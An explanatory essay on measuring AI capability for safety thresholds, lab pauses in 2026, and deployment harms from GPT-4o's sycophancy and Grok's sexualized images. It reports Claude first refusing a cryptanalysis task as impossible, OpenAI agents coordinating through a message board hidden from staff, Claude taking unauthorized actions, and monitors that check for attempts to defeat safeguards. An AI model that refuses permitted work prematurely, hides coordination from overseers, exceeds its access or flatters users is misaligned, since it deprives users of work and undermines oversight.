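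A developer who responded to a rising score by spending an afternoon checking for cryptographic ability would probably also have concluded that the model had none. Claude at first would not work on the AES problem, on the grounds that an improvement was impossible, and early runs ended with reports that there was nothing easy to find. The researcher had to keep insisting on new ideas. The discovery took about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

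Anthropic has since built CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark for this kind of work, with academic partners. Researchers can now fit a curve to results in cryptanalysis, but only because people first thought to test it.

### Judging safety research

Judging AI safety research proposals is one ability that has not kept up. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals and asked them to choose the better one in each. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models, two scored near chance and one, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

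With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so the apparent decline from the summer to November may be noise. The lack of improvement is harder to dismiss, because GPT-6.2 is far ahead of OpenAI's models of a year earlier on other measures. The benchmark might still understate the models' ability, since it measures agreement with particular experts, and people do not always agree with those experts either.

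If a dangerous ability lags behind the general score, the model is less dangerous than its score implied, so the score gives no false reassurance. The score fails as a warning when a dangerous ability runs ahead of it. TASTE is only indirect evidence that this can happen. If abilities can fall well below the general trend, some can presumably rise well above it. The TASTE result matters more directly for the acceleration argument, which is weaker if better AI also helps people find and prevent new hazards. That work includes judging which safety research is worth doing, an ability that, on this evidence, has not improved along with mathematics and programming.

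### Training compute as a legal proxy

Lawmakers have used cruder measures of general ability. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer can contest the classification, and the European Commission can designate a model on other grounds, including its number of users. California's SB-53 uses a similar threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

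The compute threshold is based on the assumption that severe risks, including ones no one has identified, come with scale. It is practical because a developer can estimate training compute before training, when there is no model to test, and no one has to think of a specific hazard first.

The definition of high-impact capabilities rests on a different assumption, that the risks worth regulating are at the frontier. This is reasonable for dangers that first appear in the newest models, but less so for those that researchers discover late. A model that competitors have overtaken no longer matches the most advanced ones, but it still has whatever hazard it carried before, and more people may be using it by then.

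The main objection to compute is that it measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year. Abilities that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, so a developer could reproduce them, along with any unlisted hazard, at a ninth of the legal threshold. Lawmakers could lower the threshold each year, but it would then cover many more harmless models.

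### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure of general ability that depends less on inputs. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

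Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of writing. To test it, researchers take text that the model has not seen and record the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next. Then:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

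Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The values of −ln(p) are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. A model that gave four tokens equal probability at each step would have the same perplexity. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, and that models began to resolve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

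Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behavior to a specified standard. They could then loosen the limits as safety methods improve. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. In their post, Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

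For unlisted hazards, perplexity has one advantage over a capability index. An index covers only abilities that someone has written a benchmark for, whereas almost any kind of knowledge can help a model predict text. OpenAI's test text is all code, but that may not matter much. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared perplexity with the Epoch index in models that anyone can download, and his results hardly changed when he switched from code to web text.

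In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from OpenAI's figures that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A drop of 0.1 would have taken four and a half years at the old rate and takes under eight months at the new one.

The years when perplexity barely improved are a problem for using it as a warning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI's models learned to reason through hard problems and to complete software tasks that take people hours. Perplexity would have given almost no warning of this progress, nearly all of which Mowshowitz attributes to training after the pretraining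 stage. He also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI had only a small amount of test text.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in response. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not register anything a model learns through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists some of his figures, which pair OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

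| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. Worse for the proposal, a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable by 12 points. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

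Kaplan also objects that a company can change the number by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. Under a limit, a company benefits from looking worse at prediction than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but probably not every subtler one. Even when companies report honestly, their figures are hard to compare because each company tests on its own code. Kaplan considers only the slopes of the two companies' curves comparable.

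He also warns that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also pointed out that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues similarly worry that unused discoveries would let a company catch up very quickly if it broke the limit or the limit were relaxed.

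Ivanov estimates that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, the Epoch index still rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On that basis, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit left them no other way to improve. Larsen and colleagues think further training may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They still support the proposal because they think it would provide some extra time and developers could amend it.

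Kaplan's objections seem right if perplexity is the only limit, but OpenAI's proposal was broader. Pachocki wrote of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan would instead track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research together. This would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3. But if a model is neither evading its monitors nor speeding up research, only overall capability could give warning of an unlisted hazard, and an index of overall capability depends on which benchmarks people have written.

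Neither measure indicates which abilities will appear at which score. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote of OpenAI's graph that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". OpenAI could link a loss of 0.76 to solving open mathematical problems only after its models had started solving them. A limit has an advantage over a warning because it can hold back abilities that no one has predicted. But developers would have to guess where the unknown dangers begin in order to set the limit.

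## What a broad threshold can trigger when the hazard is unknown

A developer can learn from a broad measure that a model may be dangerous without learning how. This is useful only if the developer has safeguards that work against unidentified dangers. Some safeguards work against them at least in part, but the filters that users are most likely to notice do not.

### Which safeguards need a named hazard

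Anthropic uses classifiers to check conversations. These are AI models "designed to detect specific types of policy violations", and some screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Engineers have to decide what a classifier should catch before they can build it, and they can't do that for a hazard nobody has described.

Protecting a model's weights is different. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. Good security keeps a thief from using the model for any purpose, including one that nobody at the company has imagined. Most other safeguards fall somewhere in between:

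| Safeguard | What the developer has to know first | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and trained refusals | What dangerous requests look like | Requests nobody thought to include |
| Securing the weights | Who might try to steal them | Harm by authorized users or by the model itself |
| Limiting access | Which users to trust | Harm by trusted users |
| Logging | Nothing about the hazard | Everything, until someone reads the logs |
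| Reviewing the logs | What counts as suspicious | Harm that looks like ordinary work |
| Staged release | How large each stage should be | Harms too rare or slow for the early stages |
| Pausing | What has to improve before work resumes | Harm from models already in use |

Staged release is the one most likely to reveal an unlisted hazard, because people use the model in ways its developer did not plan. Anthropic held its Mythos model back for four months, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. How much a developer learns from a limited release depends on how often the hazard shows itself. If a fraction q of conversations would reveal it, and reviewers would recognize it when they saw it, then:

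chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 would reveal the hazard. Reviewers would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 conversations, and they would need to read about 30,000 to reach 95%. These figures assume that reviewers would recognize the hazard, which is optimistic because nobody has told them what to look for.

### What the three policies require

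For each of its thresholds, Anthropic sets out its own plans next to more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic plans to:

- complete "moonshot" research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats, worrying behavior by staff or AI systems, and training that conflicts with its published constitution, which describes how its models should behave;
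- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by studying their internal workings;
- make its internal testers better at getting around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined;
- publish risk reports on all of this, reviewed by at least one independent outside expert.

Most of these plans would help somewhat against an unlisted hazard. The check against the constitution is especially useful here because it looks for departures from what Anthropic intended, which does not require a list of possible harms.

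The industry recommendations are much more demanding. A developer should make "a strong argument" that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. The developer should also argue that its models were not trained with dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

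These recommendations refer to catastrophic harm in general, so in principle they cover hazards that nobody has listed. A developer could make the argument about theft without knowing what a thief would do with the model. The argument about ordinary users is harder, because the developer would have to show that users could not cause a catastrophe, even in ways it had not considered.

The difference between the plans and the recommendations matters in practice because Anthropic determined in November that it had met this threshold. The plans require the company to research stronger security. Under the recommendations, it would probably need security at roughly Level 4 on the research organization RAND's scale, which GovAI describes as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. An earlier version of the policy presented some of these recommendations as commitments. It also implied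 that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, but the company dropped that language in February 2026.

Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It commits to following the recommendations when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same, and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. GovAI was critical of the change at first but came to see it as more honest than retaining a promise Anthropic would probably have broken.

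OpenAI's framework prescribes a stronger response. A Critical rating, including one for self-improvement, requires OpenAI to halt development, so the halt can start without anyone naming the eventual harm. To end it, though, OpenAI has to decide what its safeguards should protect against.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that when a model reaches a relevant critical level, Google reviews a safety case, a detailed analysis of how it has reduced the risks, before launching the model externally. For advanced levels of automated AI research, Google also does this before large-scale internal deployments, which is valuable because a model can speed up research without being released. But such a review covers only the risks that its writers listed. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary on the current version,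 also criticizes the framework for not specifying who can block a deployment.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

In June, OpenAI argued that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Two months later, it slowed down on its own. The two main reasons it gave were the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It added that rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent.

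Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced these steps on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

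The main trigger was therefore a named category, and rapid progress was only a contributing reason. The response was much broader than the trigger. OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and from each other, and it began monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring rule depends on general ability, so it covers even models with no particular talent for hacking. OpenAI said its new approach "builds on and extends beyond" the Preparedness Framework.

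Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

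Looking for unauthorized access is a safeguard that requires only a little knowledge of the danger, because the investigator doesn't need to know what a model would do after getting in. But this search would probably miss an unlisted hazard that involved no rule-breaking, such as a model that gave persuasive but harmful advice.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and he wanted risk prevention to have time to keep up. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he disclosed what Anthropic had done. The company had taken several separate measures for different reasons, though news reports tended to merge them.

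Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers did not yet meet what Amodei called "the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

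Separately, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident or credible concern about one prompted this delay. He wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months.

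Existing models stayed on sale, including two that Anthropic had released on November 9. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research also continued, and that Amodei expected it to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay".

The pretraining delay is the clearer case of acting on a broad signal, because Anthropic delayed without citing a particular danger. The work it planned for those weeks was also mostly general. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, lists fixing vulnerabilities, setting up highly restricted computing clusters, cleaning training data and replacing outside software with Anthropic's own. None of Anthropic's written plans for the automated-research threshold required a delay, so its management chose to delay.

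The release pause also had a general trigger, since Amodei justified it by the models' greater capability. But Anthropic was waiting for better classifiers, which have to be built to detect specified things. Once they are good enough, they will better protect against the kinds of misuse the company has listed, but they won't be evidence that the new models are free of other hazards. The delay may still give staff more time to notice such a hazard.

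Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Researchers could use this time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Fourteen days is about long enough for one outside evaluation of abilities that people already know how to test, but it is probably too short to find a problem nobody expects, given that Anthropic took until August to discover a break-in from January.

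### When the safeguard misses the harm

A safeguard that can be applied without knowing the hazard can still be the wrong one. Protecting a model's weights will not prevent harm caused by paying customers, and delaying the next model will not prevent harm from one already on the market. A developer that responds to every broad warning with better security might spend heavily and still not prevent the harm.

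Developers can combine several safeguards with different weaknesses, which makes it less likely that a hazard gets past all of them. The benefit depends on the weaknesses really being different. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 40% of unlisted hazards. If their failures are independent, only 6.4% of hazards get past all three (0.4³). If all three miss the same hazards, for example because they all look for rule-breaking, the figure is still 40%. Nobody has the data to tell which is closer to the truth, so a developer adding a safeguard should prefer one that works differently from those it already has.

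Outside reviewers are one way to do that. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", Johnson reports. They can start without a list of hazards, and they may notice things the company's own staff overlook. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's agents had been cooperating for months by leaving notes on a message board that employees did not know about, according to Forlini.

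### An alarm that is always on

Another objection is that a broad threshold, once crossed, will usually stay crossed. Nearly every new frontier model OpenAI trains will be at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the monitoring rule will apply to almost all of them and will no longer help anyone decide which model needs extra attention. Staff may also start to treat the warning as routine.

Some safeguards are useful even when the hazard is unknown. Fire codes require exits in every large building without predicting which ones will burn. Logging, isolation and weight security can work the same way, as permanent standards that begin when a model crosses the broad threshold. A pause can't be permanent without ending development, so a developer that relies on pauses needs a way to tell when to stop and when to resume.

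Earlier in the year, Anthropic used explicit conditions for resuming work. It paused some training for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before it could return to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Conditions like these limit how long an alarm disrupts work, and a company can write them without naming a hazard if they concern the state of its defenses.

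The other main response is to use graded thresholds. In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels" below its critical levels, which concern severe harm. The tracked levels are meant to catch risks of significant but less than severe harm sooner. Reaching one triggers an assessment and safeguards proportionate to the lower harm. Google's framework also has alert thresholds, but these only indicate that a model may be approaching a critical level.

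Google has set two tracked levels so far. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is almost identical to the critical level, except that it says "significant" instead of "severe", and the commentary on version 3.1 notes that the framework does not explain how the two differ in practice. The other, which is more relevant to unlisted hazards, covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out a significant loss of human control. The commentary calls this definition "notably vague" and considers it arguably the most important of the new levels to get right.

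Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Version 3.0 of its policy replaced two thresholds for automated AI research with a single high one. Under the earlier policy, as GovAI explains, a model reached the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

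Grading would also give developers less reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold, since the first response could be only closer monitoring. Anthropic argued that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold because the required response was so burdensome. But a mild response gives less protection, and if AI improves quickly, a model may pass the lower and higher thresholds within a few months of each other. Grading works best when developers start preparing the stronger safeguards at the lower threshold, so that they are ready before a model reaches the higher one.

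### What caution costs

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It also reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Delay also has downsides for everyone else, and Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. A developer that can't name the danger will find it hard to justify the expense and delay to customers, investors or patients.

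Most general safeguards also protect against dangers people can name. Securing a model's weights makes it harder for a terrorist to steal a model that can help with biological weapons, and that alone may justify doing it. Protection against unlisted hazards is then an additional benefit. The financial cost may also be smaller than companies fear. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what investors think about caution.

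Pausing is harder to defend this way, because its benefit depends on what people do with the time. Critics of Anthropic's measures think they gain too little of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pretraining delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. He expects more from the waiting period:

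| Waiting period, if used throughout | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These figures are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström reaches a similar order of magnitude with simpler arithmetic. If Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control of its models, waiting 14 days per generation gains 84 days. He thinks the company should stop altogether. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz likewise doubts that competent operations and moderate caution can make the risks of superintelligence acceptable.

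Lifland's figure of two to three days measures how much the pretraining delay postpones dangerous abilities. The delay can still serve Anthropic's purpose, which was to have better security in place before it began training a particular model, because its engineers get six weeks to work on that. But if the purpose is to give people time to discover hazards nobody has thought of, the date when dangerous abilities arrive matters more, and by Lifland's figure the delay barely changes it.

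The critics also disagree with Amodei about what should trigger a slowdown. He is open to limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research, but prefers to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He argues that this rewards companies for making safer technology. Lifland favors the limit on computing power. Under that limit, nobody has to decide which safeguards would be sufficient against an unlisted hazard, but a company that had done excellent safety work would be slowed as much as one that had done none.

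## Harms that depend on how a model is deployed

Measures of autonomy, research ability and general capability describe what models can do or how fast they are improving. The harm a model causes also depends on how it is deployed: who uses it, how many people use it, what it can access and what relies on it. A company can change any of these overnight without retraining the model or changing its results on any capability test.

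### Users, vulnerability, access and reliance

The number of users matters because rare failures add up. Suppose that in one of every 10 million conversations, a chatbot gives dangerous advice and the user follows it. A trial of 10,000 conversations would almost certainly include no such case, but 500 million conversations a week would produce about 50.

Users also differ in how easily a model can hurt them. In 2025, someone posing as a person with an eating disorder told ChatGPT that they embraced their hunger pangs and asked for affirmations. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, quotes part of the reply: "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." Most people would find this absurd, but it could be dangerous for someone starving themselves.

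A model's access determines what its mistakes can affect. Misreading an instruction wastes a few minutes if the model can only draft text for a person to check, but it could delete a company's records if the model has permission to change them. Access was also decisive in the Claude break-ins, when a configuration error connected a simulated exercise to the real internet.

Harm can also increase without any change in the model if an institution comes to rely on it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. The model misses 2% of them, and a pharmacist who checks independently misses 5%, so 0.1% get past both. If the hospital drops the pharmacist's check to save money, 2% get through, which is 20 times as many.

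### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic (too eager to please). Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and such feedback can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

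The update had passed through several kinds of review:

| Check before release | What it measured | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | The results generally looked good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | None of them tracked sycophancy |
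| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | The users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's tests for the risks in its Preparedness Framework would not have helped either, because a model can agree with someone's bad idea without having any dangerous knowledge.

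The user trial was misleading because it measured approval, which was close to what the update had trained the model to get. A user may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encourages them to quit their job in a rage. A change that slightly pleases 99% of users and badly harms the other 1% can also look like an improvement on average.

In the terms of the safety frameworks, this was an overlooked hazard, and preventing it did not require discovering a new kind of danger. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

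OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25, and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It did not say how many people were affected. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, but many of them would not have used the updated model during those few days, and most of those who did probably came to no harm. With that many users, even a small vulnerable share would matter. If a tenth of them used the update, and one in 1,000 of those people was vulnerable, it would have reached 50,000 vulnerable people.

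Later figures suggest that emotional reliance continued after the rollback. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users then, so this would be about 1.2 million people. The estimate does not show that the attachment harmed them or that ChatGPT caused it, and OpenAI cautioned that small differences in method could change such figures considerably.

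No broad measure would have given warning of the April update, because flattery requires neither autonomy nor research ability. A general ability score would have directed attention to o3 instead, a much more capable model that OpenAI had released the week before. People's use of ChatGPT had also changed, which no test of the model could detect. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year, and OpenAI wrote that during that time people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more.

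### Grok's images on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's company, which also owned the social network X at the time. At the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photos of real people, in many cases to undress women and children or pose them sexually. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

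The ability involved was editing photos from written instructions. X offered users the feature on December 29, according to Newswav, and the surge came two days later, after Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Software for making fake sexual images was much older. One of the largest forums for such material hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

Grok has a public account on X, so a user could request an altered photo in a single line of text and the account would post it for anyone to see. Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, told the reporters that earlier tools had never been so widely distributed, so easy to use or so integrated into a large platform.

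Estimates of the harm depend on which images are counted. Conger and colleagues conservatively put the number of sexualized images of women at 1.8 million, or 41% of the total. The Center estimated about three million, but it also counted images of men and children and covered a slightly longer period. It found 101 sexualized images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled this up to about 23,000 across all images, which Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts at 4.6 million. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

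X reduced the harm the same way it had caused it, by changing the product. On January 8 it limited image creation on Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it announced that the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. People could still make sexual images in private on Grok's own app and website, so the ability remained available, but without a public audience.

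British law also treats the two settings differently. The Online Safety Act does not generally cover images that a chatbot makes for one person. Ofcom, the communications regulator, could therefore investigate images that Grok posted on X, where users share material with each other, but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom opened its investigation of X on January 12. The European Commission followed two weeks later, and Britain's data protection regulator on February 3. Ofcom also planned to use its own accounts and devices to test Grok as X deployed it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

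The investigations have taken much longer than the harm did. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by mid-October the regulator had narrowed the case to illegal content but had not reached a finding. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission's investigation was also still open in December.

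After the harm had occurred, the European Union added a named category of banned AI systems: those built to make sexual images of people without their consent, or of children. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that it was not in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025. The Council, which represents the member states, introduced it in March.

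A time horizon would not have revealed this danger, because editing a photo is a short task, and neither would a measure of automated research. Image models had improved for years along with other AI, but even a general score that tracked this progress would not have led anyone to expect a 14-fold increase at one company in the last days of December. The company's staffing was a more specific warning. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while an estimated 83.5 million people a month were using Grok by the end of the year.

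### The claim that safety is not a property of a model

*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that most questions about AI safety can't be answered without specifying the setting in which a model is used. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures people to a malicious page. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the model writes it without access to the page. A model could refuse to help with phishing only by refusing to write emails, which would also block much legitimate work. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defenses against misuse have to be outside the model, such as email scanners.

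They still see a use for testing abilities. They think testers should find out what new things a model lets attackers do, so that others can prepare defenses. They see no point in asking whether people can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. Developers use their thresholds as a similar warning, but this one would go to email providers and banks as well as to the developer.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children, which they accept are harmful in any setting, so models should refuse to make them. They first listed nonconsensual sexual images of adults as another exception, then corrected themselves after a reader objected that a model can't detect whether the person consented. They still consider it reasonable for a developer to refuse all requests for nude images, because this burdens legitimate users much less than refusing all requests for emails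 would.

The Grok case seems to support the argument in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. The product's design explains the scale of the harm, but better refusals would have prevented much of it. Grok sometimes had the information it needed to refuse. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok still produced sexualized images when users explicitly stated that the people in them had not consented. The original essay by Narayanan and Kapoor makes a similar concession, so the two essays differ mostly in emphasis.

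Sycophancy fits the claim less well. The essay is mainly about misuse, and GPT-4o's sycophancy did not come from misuse. Testers could also look for this behavior in the model itself, and OpenAI added tests for it after the rollback. Those tests can show how often a model agrees with a bad idea, but not how many people will bring bad ideas to it or what they will do next.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose evaluating a system at three layers. For false information, for example, the capability layer covers how often the system produces it. The human interaction layer covers whether people believe it, which may depend on who they are and how the product labels its output. The systemic layer covers effects on a whole society, such as a loss of trust in the media, and some of these appear only at large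 scale.

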